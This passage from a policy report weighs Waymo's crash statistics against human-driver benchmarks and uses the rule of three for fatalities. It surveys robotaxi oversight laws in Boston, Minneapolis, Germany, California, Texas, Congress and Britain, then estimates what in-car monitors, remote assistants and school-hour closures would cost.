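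The comparison also lacks mileage data, because companies have to report crashes but not how far their cars drove, and Waymo publishes its mileage only for trips without a human driver. Nobody outside the companies can work out whether cars with operators crash less often per mile. The figures also end before Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin with safety monitors on board in June 2025. A city considering an operator requirement would learn a lot if regulators made companies report supervised and driverless miles separately, as Teoh and colleagues recommend.

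### Driverless cars and ordinary drivers

The evidence comparing driverless cars with people driving ordinary cars is much better, at least for Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by the company, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025. Crashes between vehicles at junctions that led to any reported injury were 96% less frequent than for human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent, and Waymo was not significantly worse in any type of crash studied.

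Waymo has since extended the figures to 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas, up to June 2026. It estimates how many injury crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance there. The table gives the main types of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
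| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Across all crash types, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (about three instead of 58).

The smallest improvement is in rear-end crashes, where the other driver is usually the one who fails to stop. Among two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Teoh and colleagues found 13 in which someone drove into a Waymo car and two in which the Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a similar pattern across all companies. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers the two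 numbers are equal. The ratio would make driverless cars look safer than they are if their abrupt braking caused some of the collisions, but Jang found no sign of this in the data.

The independent IIHS study supports Waymo's results. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Teoh and colleagues found 64 crashes that were or might have been worth reporting to the police, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, very close to Waymo's own figure despite different methods. It would now be hard to argue that a typical human driver is safer than a Waymo car on the roads where the company operates.

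### How much depends on the benchmark

Waymo's human benchmark starts with police records and traffic volumes from the places where its cars drive. The company leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts its cars visit most. It then adds injury crashes not reported to the police, which a federal study put at 32% of the total. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage from 82% to about 74%. The correction is reasonable, but it also raises the number of avoided injuries that Waymo publicizes. In September 2026, the company announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury. Without the correction, the same calculation gives about 515.

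Geography makes an even bigger difference. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding areas, where the streets are less crowded, and didn't add unreported crashes. Against their benchmark, Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco was 76% lower, compared with 90% lower by the company's calculation. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that crash rates per mile are comparable only if the roads and operating conditions also match.

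People crash far more often per mile late at night, when Waymo's cars do a relatively large share of their driving. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues adjusted for this in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, using 127 million Waymo miles. Human drivers covering the same places at the same hours would have had 1.41 to 1.71 times the average crash rate, so a benchmark that ignores place and time would understate Waymo's advantage. After the adjustment, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes.

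Some of the apparent benefit arises because about half of Waymo's cars in the IIHS sample had nobody on board to injure. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the difference in severity between driverless and human crashes. Among the more serious crashes, someone was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars, 44% of those in which the driverless car was carrying people, and 66% of those involving human drivers. However, empty seats can't explain the lower number of pedestrian injuries or the 82% fall in crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle.

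Two other limits are more relevant to a decision about overseers. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage for such a calculation, so the results can't be assumed to hold for other companies. And the human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues defend this as a comparison with how people actually drive, but they add that a lower crash rate does not by itself make a car safe. A city that required a safety operator would put a sober, trained employee in the car with the automated driving system, and the average motorist is a poor guide to how well the two would do together. Taxi or ride-hail drivers would be a closer comparison, but Waymo says there are no public data good enough to make it.

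### Why a good average does not settle the school gate

Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, said in Smart Cities Dive that people should judge autonomous vehicles on data from millions of miles and not on "a single viral video". That is sound advice for judging overall safety, but most of those miles are ordinary driving, so the average can look good even if the vehicles drive badly in rare situations.

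The pedestrian figures show how this could happen. Suppose 1% of Waymo's 271 million miles were past schools at opening or closing time, and that human drivers injure pedestrians there at twice their usual rate. Human drivers would then have had about two such crashes in those miles, and Waymo's cars would have had about four if they were twice as dangerous. Waymo had seven pedestrian injury crashes altogether, so four could have happened near schools and three elsewhere, and the overall reduction would still be 93%. The 1% and the doubled rates are invented, and there is no evidence that Waymo's cars are worse near schools, but the published average would be the same if they were.

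The independent data are even more limited. Teoh and colleagues had only one police-reportable Waymo crash with a pedestrian in their data. They estimate that such crashes were 76% less frequent than for human drivers, but the confidence interval runs from 97% less frequent to 69% more frequent.

Most of what went wrong around schools and roadworks is also missing from these statistics. Passing a school bus's stop arm without hitting anyone isn't counted as a crash, and Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where cars drove into closed lanes. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), the company's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said he was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, and pointed out that none of the Austin incidents had involved a collision. But collisions with children beside school buses are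 so rare, whoever is driving, that a few months without one in a single city can't show that Waymo's cars are safer.

Quartz (2026) reports another criticism from analysts, that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped. Such maps are out of date at temporary roadworks, so the average may be least informative there. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), a study of injuries in crashes involving automated cars, recommends that regulators monitor particular scenarios instead of adding up all events. For example, repeated low-speed scrapes in tight spaces call for a different response from repeated conflicts with pedestrians in ordinary traffic.

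### The rule of three

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, and they are too rare for even Waymo's mileage to settle much. Statisticians use a simple rule to work out how much a run without any deaths can prove. If deaths occur at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). A rate is too high to be believable, at 95% confidence, if it would give the observed result less than 5% of the time. The limit is therefore where

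e^(−rn) = 0.05

which gives rn = ln 20, or almost exactly 3. After n miles without a death, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n.

The United States has recently had about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show that a fleet's rate is lower, a company needs 250 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.000000012). If there is one death, it needs about 395 million miles, and if there are three, about 650 million.

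Waymo has now passed 250 million miles, but the rule applies only if nobody died, and the company reports deaths together with serious injuries. It says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. Waymo estimates that its cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 for human drivers. This is encouraging, but the estimate doesn't show how many of the three were fatal, and it leaves out cases for which Waymo could not obtain the police report.

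The IIHS study found no deaths in 50 million miles of Waymo driving. By the rule of three, that shows only that the death rate was below 6 per 100 million miles, which is five times the national average. The human drivers in the study were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or 1.1 over the distance Waymo drove. Cars as dangerous as those drivers would have no fatal crashes over that distance about a third of the time.

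The mileage needed also depends on which human benchmark the cars are compared with. The national figure counts deaths on all roads, including freeways, whereas the IIHS figure counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes on non-freeway roads in the cities where Waymo operates. Against the IIHS figure, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough to show that the cars do better. All of these mileage totals combine many versions of the software, so a good record over 250 million miles is weaker evidence about a new version, as the release that caused the school bus recall shows.

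The same rule is more useful for common situations. To show that its cars illegally pass fewer than one in 10,000 stopped school buses, Waymo would need 30,000 encounters without a violation. Its cars meet thousands of stopped buses a week, so at 3,000 a week it could collect that evidence in ten school weeks. A regulator could require this evidence for each major software release and have outsiders check the recordings.

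### The same scene, three ways

None of these studies compares the options that a city or regulator would choose between. That would require a test in which the system alone, a remote assistant and a driver all face the same difficult scenes. The crash-rate studies compare Waymo cars, which have remote assistance available, with the average motorist. The laboratory studies measure how people supervise automation, but not whether the automation would have managed without them.

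The scene on East Oltorf Street came close to being an unplanned comparison of human drivers and autonomous vehicles, but a single scene can't show which does better in general, and the drivers on camera were not a representative sample.

Researchers could build a proper test from recordings of stopped buses, improvised lane closures and vans outside schools. They would run the software in simulation with remote assistance switched off, send the same scenes to remote assistants at their normal workstations with the usual delay, and have drivers handle them in a simulator. If one option went wrong in 4% of scenes and another in 2%, the researchers would need about 1,100 scenes per option to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

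The choice of scenes would matter as much as the number. A sample drawn only from cases in which the car requested help would omit the mistakes it made without asking, such as driving past a closure sign. The people tested would also need to meet the hard scenes without warning during a normal shift, since people pay more attention when they expect a test. Safety operators would need a separate trial in which they supervise the software for hours, because someone who is driving is more alert than someone who is only watching.

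The law determines the correct response to a stopped bus but not to the van outside the school, and even specialists disagree about cases like the van. The researchers could ask parents, cyclists, delivery drivers and passengers to rate decisions in such cases blind. The companies already have much of the material, because their cars record these scenes and their logs can show what the software proposed and what the assistant replied.

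## What the law requires of human oversight

Legislators have had to write their rules without results from any such test. A law on human oversight may require a person who can make moral judgements, a person who can drive, or only someone who can be reached and will take responsibility. Someone hired for one of these jobs may be of little use in another. A licensed driver in the front seat of the taxi behind the van, for example, might have no authority to cross the solid line, and a company's emergency contact might have no view of the street.

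### Boston's proposed ordinance

In July 2025, Boston city councillors Erin Murphy and Henry Santana proposed an ordinance that would require a person in every driverless taxi. According to its full title in the City of Boston's *City Council Committee On Government Operations Hearing On Docket #1432*, the ordinance is meant to protect "Workers, Emergency First Responders, and Residents".

Reason's *Union-Backed Boston Ordinance Would Require Drivers in Driverless Waymos* (2025) reports that, under the proposed ordinance, no company could offer a commercial service until an advisory committee of city officials and union representatives had studied the effects on traffic and employment. The committee would then tell the mayor whether to allow the vehicles. Any permit the mayor issued would have to require a "human safety operator". Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis* quotes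 the draft's condition that this operator "is physically present", and Bloomberg Law's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025) adds that the operator must be able to intervene.

*‘Attack on our way of life’* (Cristantiello, 2025) reports that the councillors did not vote after a hearing on 28 October 2025 and that the proposal's wording could still change. At the hearing, Matthew Walsh of Waymo called the proposal "an unprecedented ban". Greg Donnelly, who runs a centre for blind people, said that human drivers "routinely" refuse blind passengers. On the other side, the rideshare driver Alfred Potter described taking a 90-year-old man home from hospital and finding him somewhere to relieve himself on the way.

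Potter's story is a good example of moral judgement that has little to do with steering. But the proposed operator's job is to monitor the vehicle and take control if necessary. It doesn't cover looking after passengers, though an operator might well do so anyway. Donnelly's worry is less serious for a taxi with an operator than for an ordinary taxi, because the company's software would decide whom to pick up.

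For now the ordinance would change little, because Massachusetts does not allow driverless taxis. State legislators have proposed opposing bills. Two identical bills from June 2025 would let cars operate without a driver and stop cities from regulating them, although vehicles weighing 10,000 pounds or more would still need a driver. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to the safety of autonomous vehicles* (2025) would instead forbid companies to carry passengers without a person on board. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* that the governor's office had planned to legalise driverless ride services through an economic development bill, but dropped the provision in spring 2026 after the App Drivers Union objected.

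### The veto in Minneapolis

Minneapolis came closer to passing such a law. Its council approved an ordinance on 1 October 2026, according to *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (Longworth, 2026). From October 2027, the ordinance would have required each autonomous rideshare vehicle to carry a human safety monitor with a driving licence, paid at least the minimum wage. An earlier draft, quoted in *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (Rogelberg, 2026), gave the monitor "immediate access to controls for steering, braking, and acceleration".

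Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance because he said requiring a driver in a driverless car doesn't make sense, according to KYMA's *Minneapolis Mayor vetoes new robotaxi rules* (2026). His spokesperson called the ordinance "a back door ban" that would tempt the state to overrule the city, according to MPR News' *Waymo robotaxi regulation up for Minneapolis City Council vote* (2026). Frey wanted the state to take the lead.

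Supporters mainly wanted to protect thousands of rideshare jobs. Councillor Robin Wonsley argued that automation has a record of displacing workers, and others said the delay until 2027 would give the city time to study the technology. On 15 October the council tried to override the veto. FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (2026) reports that the attempt failed. CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance* gives the vote as 7 to 5, and the supporters needed nine votes. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026) reports that Wonsley promised to keep trying.

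Waymo's own test cars in Minneapolis have people behind the wheel, which weakens Frey's first objection. A driver in a car that can drive itself makes sense at least while the company is learning the streets. The objection that the ordinance amounts to a ban is stronger, because a company that must always employ a monitor cannot offer a driverless service. The city may also have lacked the power to impose this requirement, since state legislators failed to agree on a law in spring 2026 and it is unclear whether Minnesota's cities can regulate the cars on their own.

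As reported, the Minneapolis terms require a monitor who can drive. The monitor needs a licence and, at least in the draft, access to the controls. Neither condition covers when to break a traffic rule or whose interests to put first. The reported terms also omit shift length, training and attention, which research on vigilance suggests would largely determine whether a monitor catches a problem. A council that wanted monitors for safety would have good reason to add such conditions, though they matter much less if the aim is to preserve jobs.

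A bill in the Minnesota Legislature has the same emphasis. It defines a "human safety operator" as a "natural person who is properly licensed" to operate the vehicle, and it would create an advisory board on how commercial autonomous vehicles affect labour and small businesses. St. Paul is moving more slowly. In the week of the failed override, its council asked the city's planning commission to study the vehicles and suggest rules on safety, data sharing and worker protection.

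### How Germany's technical supervisor approves a manoeuvre

German law requires human oversight of autonomous vehicles but allows it to be remote. The Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, allows Level 4 vehicles to drive without anyone on board in areas that the authorities have approved. Each vehicle must have a technical supervisor, who must be a natural person, so a company can't give the job to software. The supervisor can approve manoeuvres and deactivate the automated driving function, but does not have to watch the vehicle all the time.

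Suppose the taxi behind the van is in a German city, and crossing the solid line would break the law there. Sections 1e and 1f of the Act set out what happens:

1. The taxi works out that it can continue only by violating traffic law, and puts itself into a minimal risk condition.
2. It proposes one or more manoeuvres to the supervisor, such as passing the van through the oncoming lane, and sends data for judging the situation.
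3. The supervisor assesses the proposal. If the data are good enough to judge by and the manoeuvre would not endanger road safety, the supervisor must approve it.
4. The taxi carries out the manoeuvre itself.

The Act also lets a supervisor specify a manoeuvre in some cases where the vehicle cannot manage on its own. The vehicle must check the manoeuvre and refuse it if it would endanger people. If the radio link fails, the vehicle must again seek a minimal risk condition. The supervisor never steers. Germany regulates remote driving separately, under an ordinance that took effect in December 2025.

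This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring moral judgement during a trip. A person must decide whether the vehicle may break a rule, and the vehicle must supply the information for that decision. The tracking condition seemed to call for asking a remote assistant about the whole street and not only the van, and the German supervisor faces roughly that broad question.

The supervisor's discretion is narrow, though. The Act requires supervisors to approve a manoeuvre they find safe, so they apparently can't refuse just because passing the van would make a cyclist wait. Their judgement is mostly about what counts as endangering road safety, and the Act sets no numerical threshold for that. If a tall van hid part of the oncoming lane, one supervisor might approve a slow pass at a very small risk of a collision, while another might refuse any pass until the lane was fully visible.

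Germany's 2022 ordinance implementing the Act treats supervision as a technical job. It required supervisors to have a driving licence and a qualification as an engineer or certified technician in a field such as vehicle or electrical engineering. That background would help a supervisor understand a sensor fault, but it is less obviously useful for judging whether a group of children is about to cross the road.

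The procedure also has the same weakness as remote assistance, because it starts only when the vehicle recognises that continuing would break the law.

German law involves a person when the vehicle has stopped and can wait. For collisions that the vehicle can't avoid, when there is no time to consult anyone, the Act relies on moral rules written in advance. The accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority, and if it can't avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics. Both requirements follow the German ethics commission's report.

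### Thirty seconds to reach someone in California

California's rules on remote staff mostly require that other people be able to reach them. Its 2018 rules for testing driverless cars required a communication link to a remote operator, who had to hold the right class of driving licence and be able to talk to the passengers. Since 1 July 2026, section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code has also required that people outside the car be able to speak to the company.

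The new standard is mainly for emergencies. According to San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, emergency dispatchers, or responders standing beside a car, must be connected to a remote assistant within 30 seconds. The assistant must have "situational awareness of the vehicle and the ability to affect its movement", so a call centre that could only take messages would not be enough.

The 30-second limit on answering calls would have made a difference during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, when dispatchers' calls to Waymo averaged about five minutes. But companies certify their own compliance in their permit applications, and SFMTA objects that the state's amended regulations provide no other way to enforce the limit. The agency wants regular figures on how often companies meet it.

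The rule requires a responsible contact who can also do something about the car. It does not require the assistant to make difficult decisions, since a firefighter who wants a car moved has usually made the important one already. The same 2024 legislation lets emergency officials order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area, and requires the company to direct them to do so within two minutes. The public official, not the company, weighs the emergency against the passengers' journeys.

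These rules don't specify what an assistant may tell a car to do at the school gate. The assistant who sends the taxi across the solid line could answer every emergency call within 30 seconds and still have no training in when a car should break a rule. California police can now send a company a notice when its driverless car commits a traffic violation, which makes the company answerable after the trip. The notice would not show whether the software or an assistant made the choice.

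Senator Markey has promised legislation with "strong, enforceable regulations" on remote assistance for autonomous vehicles and asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' practices, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. The standards his office has described, on where assistants work and what qualifications they have, would test competence. To regulate assistants' judgement, a bill would also have to specify which manoeuvres they may authorise and what they must be able to see first.

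### Licences and emergency plans in Texas

Most of the human oversight Texas requires happens before the trip. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes regulations, introduced after robotaxis blocked first responders, that require licensing and emergency response plans.

The statute behind them, passed in 2025, requires companies to obtain state authorisation before they run commercial vehicles without a person on board. A company must state that its vehicles can obey traffic law and can reach a minimal risk condition if the automated driving system fails. Its emergency plan must tell police officers and firefighters how to contact its support staff and how to deal with a vehicle safely. The plan requires a responsible contact, as in California, but neither the plan nor the authorisation requires a person to approve a manoeuvre.

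The state can restrict, suspend or revoke an authorisation if it finds that the vehicles endanger the public. In the dispute over Austin's school buses, the school district could only ask Waymo to stop operating during school hours, and Waymo could refuse, because a 2017 Texas law forbids cities and other local bodies to regulate automated vehicles. Under the new scheme, a state official could weigh the children's safety against the passengers' journeys and order a pause.

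The power will help only if the state is willing to use it and can see the fleet's records. In Austin, a company's statement that its cars can obey the law was in doubt.

### Federal recalls and vehicles without steering wheels

US federal law has no general requirement that a human oversee an autonomous vehicle during a trip. It makes manufacturers responsible for the vehicle, including its software, and requires them to recall vehicles with a safety defect. The statute defines safety as protecting the public from "unreasonable risk of accidents".

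The word "unreasonable" leaves room for moral judgement, because someone must decide how much risk to children is acceptable in exchange for a useful service. The manufacturer usually decides first, and NHTSA can challenge its decision. In the school bus recall, Waymo judged the risk partly against the record of human drivers. The law requires a responsible company that will act on the decision.

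ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that on 30 July 2026 NHTSA cleared Amazon's Zoox to charge for rides in vehicles with four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel. The approval covers up to 2,500 vehicles over two years, and Zoox still needs permission from states and cities. In June the agency had proposed a rule to allow robotaxis without brake pedals, which was still pending when it cleared Zoox. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency was "removing unnecessary barriers to innovation" while it wrote performance requirements.

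Two similar ordinances could apply differently to a Zoox vehicle, which has no steering wheel. Boston's proposal requires an operator who can intervene, and someone with an emergency stop button might qualify. That person could stop the car but not drive it around the van, so they would be no help at the school gate, where the taxi has already stopped. The Minneapolis draft required access to steering, braking and acceleration, which a Zoox vehicle can't provide unless the company adds some other control.

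### Whether Congress or a state can overrule a city

Federal law limits what states and cities can require of a vehicle. If a federal safety standard covers some aspect of a vehicle's performance, any state or city standard for that aspect must be identical. A city could not, for instance, set its own brake test for robotaxis. But requiring a person on board looks more like a rule about who may operate a taxi service, which states have traditionally controlled. Once NHTSA has performance standards for automated driving, companies could argue that requiring an operator amounts to rejecting vehicles that meet those standards.

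A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would move more of this authority to the federal government. A House subcommittee held a hearing on a draft in January 2026, and the bill was still in committee early that year. It would require companies to make a documented safety case for their vehicles, let NHTSA exempt many more vehicles from existing standards, and stop states and cities from setting their own rules for how automated driving systems perform. It might also override an operator requirement if a court treated the operator as part of the vehicle's performance rather than as a condition of running a taxi business.

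The safety case would be a form of engineering oversight, and could cover moral choices if regulators required it. A company might have to explain why its cars wait 30 seconds behind a van, or how fast they pass a queue outside a school. If the safety case covered only crashes, the same law could remove a city's power to regulate those choices without giving that power to anyone else.

Members of Congress have also proposed narrower rules. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews. These standards could address the Boston paramedic's worry without an operator in each car, if the cars met them in practice.

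Cities have more often had to worry about their own states. Minneapolis's mayor feared that an operator requirement would provoke Minnesota into overruling the city, and the Massachusetts bills to legalise driverless cars would cancel an ordinance like Boston's. In California, the state authorises autonomous vehicle services. San Diego's council passed a resolution in September 2026 calling for local control, according to The San Diego Voice & Viewpoint's *City Council Passes Resolution Calling for Local Control Over Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), but such a resolution does not itself make any rules.

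The dispute over authority affects which moral questions anyone considers. City officials know where school queues form and which cycle lanes taxis block, while a national regulator can compare fleets and require a company to change its software everywhere. Neither has much reason to do the other's work. A federal law could let cities decide where taxis stop and how they behave around particular schools, while preventing each state from writing its own braking standard.

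### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard for how automated vehicles drive and makes named companies responsible for meeting it. The government must write a statement of safety principles, which it will use to assess whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. It must design the principles with the aim of making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making Britain's roads safer overall than they would be without them.

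The phrase closely follows the criminal law on human drivers. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a person drives carelessly if their driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, and a court takes account of the circumstances. Driving past a school at 20 mph may be careful on an empty road at midnight but careless at half past eight in the morning, when a line of cars hides the children.

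This standard is higher than the average driver's, so Waymo's lower crash rate would not by itself show that the company met it. The simulated alert driver in Waymo's account of the Santa Monica crash is closer to the standard, but a careful driver might also have approached the school more slowly.

Formally, the standard requires the vehicle to drive competently. It also involves some moral judgement, because a careful driver gives enough weight to other people's safety. British law has a separate offence of driving without reasonable consideration for others, which applies when someone's driving inconveniences them. The taxi that repeatedly makes oncoming cyclists brake would be a more natural case for that offence than for an American recall. However, prosecutors bring this charge against a driver, so they could not bring it over a driverless taxi.

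The Act deals with this by assigning responsibility to organisations. The authorised self-driving entity answers for how the vehicle drives. When nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must also detect and respond to problems during the journey, though it doesn't have to watch each vehicle in readiness to intervene immediately. Each organisation must nominate an individual who answers for the safety information it gives to the authorities, and false or missing information can lead to prosecution. This partly meets the tracing condition in meaningful human control, because a regulator knows whom to ask before anything has gone wrong.

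Government inspectors can investigate a serious incident to learn from it, without assigning blame. The German ethics commission had asked for something similar. Cities also have more say than they do in Texas, because a company needs the local licensing authority's consent to get a permit for a taxi-like service. In London, that authority is Transport for London.

The Highway Code lets British drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle, if necessary and if the road is clear. At the school gate, the taxi would not need anyone's permission to go round the van, but it would still have to determine whether the van was stationary for long enough to make crossing necessary, and whether the road half hidden behind it was clear.

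### Mounting the pavement and edging through a crowd

Before Parliament passed the Act, the Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart asked the public how such a vehicle should behave in situations where good drivers sometimes break or bend a rule. One question in their first consultation paper, in 2018, was whether a car should be able to mount the pavement to avoid a collision, let an emergency vehicle pass or keep traffic moving. They also asked whether people would accept a car that never did so.

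The three reasons for mounting the pavement should be judged differently. If an ambulance comes up behind the taxi at the school gate, moving half a metre onto an empty pavement could save a life and do almost no harm, but it would be reckless if children were standing there. Keeping traffic moving is a much weaker reason, and a car that used the pavement whenever the road was slow would soon make it useless to people in wheelchairs or with prams. Engineers could write a rule that allowed only the first of these moves, if the software could reliably tell that the pavement was empty.

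The commissions' harder question was whether a car should ever "edge through" a crowd of pedestrians, so that someone who does not move "faces some chance of being injured". Human drivers creep forward this way outside stadiums and at busy crossings, and people make room because they believe the car might touch them.

If a car never edges forward, people can block it for as long as they like. When pupils are crossing the road after school, this may be only a nuisance, and the car should clearly wait. But it could be dangerous if someone in the crowd is threatening a passenger. However, a company that programs its cars to edge forward has decided in advance to impose a small risk on people who are only standing in the road, and who may not have seen the car or be able to move. A human driver who edges forward can at least see whether the person in front is, for example, on crutches.

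These were requests for the public to make moral judgements years before any particular trip. In their final report in 2022, the commissions recommended a forum where regulators, developers and others could work out how road rules should apply to self-driving vehicles. The Act requires a vehicle to drive with an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic offence, which leaves room for an occasional justified breach without specifying which breaches are justified.

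The safety principles are an obvious place to settle some of this. The government collected evidence on them between June and September 2025 and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. The principles could require a company to show, before authorisation, how its cars handle a crowded crossing or an ambulance in a blocked street. If they only restate the requirement that the car match a careful and competent driver, each company will have to decide whether such a driver would ever edge through a crowd.

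## What each requirement would do to cost and deployment

Waymo objected that requiring a human monitor in every car would be a "de facto ban" (quoted in Rogelberg), and the mayor of Minneapolis made the same objection. Whether they are right depends mainly on how much a monitor adds to the cost of a ride. A city or state could instead rely on engineering oversight alone, close certain places or hours to driverless cars, or require a remote person to approve exceptions.

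### The price of a monitor

In February 2026 Waymo had 3,000 vehicles, which gave over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week. Suppose someone sits in each vehicle for 100 hours a week and costs the company $20 an hour. The weekly bill is

3,000 × 100 × $20 = $6 million

which comes to $15 a ride.

The hours and the hourly cost are both assumptions. A hundred hours fits the mileage reasonably well, because it implies an average speed of about 13 mph, including time spent waiting. If the company could give the same rides with 60 staffed hours per car, the addition would fall to $9, while 140 hours would raise it to $21. The $20 hourly cost has to cover training, breaks and payroll taxes as well as wages, so it is probably too low for an expensive city.

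Newer figures give similar results. Stumpf reports about 4,000 cars and half a million rides a week for autumn 2026, and at those numbers the monitor would add $16 per ride. California's cars seem to be busier. They gave about 357,000 rides a week in September, and *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) repeats Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. On those figures, the monitor would add at least $12 per ride.

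A service with human monitors is possible, since ordinary taxi companies also pay for drivers. But the company would be paying for a person as well as for the sensors and computers meant to replace one. It might accept that for some months while it learned a city's streets. If the requirement were permanent, "de facto ban" would be a fair description.

Much of the money would pay for people to ride in cars without passengers. According to Hubbard, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California between July and September 2026 had no passenger on board. A city could exempt these cars, but the exemption would have covered both the car that hit the girl in Santa Monica and the one that passed the school bus on East Oltorf Street.

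The safety benefit also looks small for the cost. At the rate in Waymo's own crash figures, four million miles a week would produce about 2.7 injury crashes, most of them not serious. Monitors would cost $2.2 million per injury crash prevented if they prevented all of them, and almost $9 million if they prevented a quarter. The crash studies so far don't show what fraction monitors would prevent.

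The rule would protect jobs mostly by keeping the cars away. If each car needed 100 hours of monitoring a week, a fleet of 200, about the size of Waymo's in Miami, would need 500 full-time monitors. That is fewer than the thousands of rideshare jobs that supporters in Minneapolis wanted to protect.

### Forty-three cars to one assistant

Remote staff cost far less because each one serves many cars, and the saving grows with the fleet. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that the company intends to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, partly by spending $5 billion it had just borrowed. Stumpf attributes the plan to people familiar with it and adds an interim goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Waymo would have to double its fleet in about ten weeks to meet that goal, so the 20,000 target could easily slip.

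The table compares the two kinds of staffing for a fleet of that size. It assumes that Waymo keeps its February ratio of 70 assistants to 3,000 vehicles, that the cars are as busy as they were then, and that each worker costs $20 an hour and works 40 hours a week.

| | Remote assistants | A monitor in each operating vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Average number on duty | 470 | 11,900 |
| Full-time jobs | 2,000 | 50,000 |
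| Cost per ride | $0.59 | $15 |

About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, so the company probably pays less than 59 cents. If a law required qualified engineers, as Germany's ordinance did, and they cost $60 an hour, Waymo would pay about $1.80.

A rule that made cars get approval for every exception would generate more requests. California's data include a partial count of how often Waymo's cars need help. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. At that rate, the four million miles driven each week in February would have produced about 19,600 stops a week, or one every 36 minutes for each assistant on duty. Assistants are probably busier than this because they may also answer requests from cars that haven't stopped.

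If the new rule raised the rate to 20 requests per 1,000 miles and each request took an assistant two minutes, the existing team would spend less than a quarter of its time on requests. Even if the team had to double in size to answer promptly, the rule would add only another 59 cents a ride.

Peak demand for human assistance is harder to staff than average demand. San Francisco's power cut left emergency dispatchers waiting on Waymo's hotline. School traffic would cause a smaller peak every weekday morning, when many cars might meet blocked lanes at once. Waymo would need spare assistants at those hours, or its cars would wait longer and hold up the traffic behind them.

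The assistance rate per mile was the same in the second and third quarters, although rides fell and empty miles rose. A company that sends empty cars around a city therefore needs more assistants without earning more fares. The estimate of 470 also assumes that better software does not reduce the need for help. If better software halved requests per mile, about half as many assistants might be enough.

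### Closing the service at school hours

Austin's school district wanted Waymo to stop for a total of almost 41 hours of each school week, or 24% of it. Those hours probably account for a higher share of rides, because fewer people travel in the middle of the night, but California's published data don't divide rides by hour.

The estimates below apply different restrictions to Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides in February, as if every city had adopted them. They assume each day has the same number of rides. The shares of weekday rides are guesses.

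| Restriction on school days | Share of weekday rides affected | Rides lost in a week | Share of the week's rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin's requested hours, whole city | 40% | 114,000 | 29% |
| 7:30–9:00 a.m. and 2:30–4:00 p.m., whole city | 15% | 43,000 | 11% |
| The same three hours, only on streets beside schools | 1.5% | 4,300 | 1% |

If only a third of weekday rides fell within Austin's hours, the loss would be 24% instead of 29%. Averaged over a year with 36 school weeks, the 29% loss would be about 20%.

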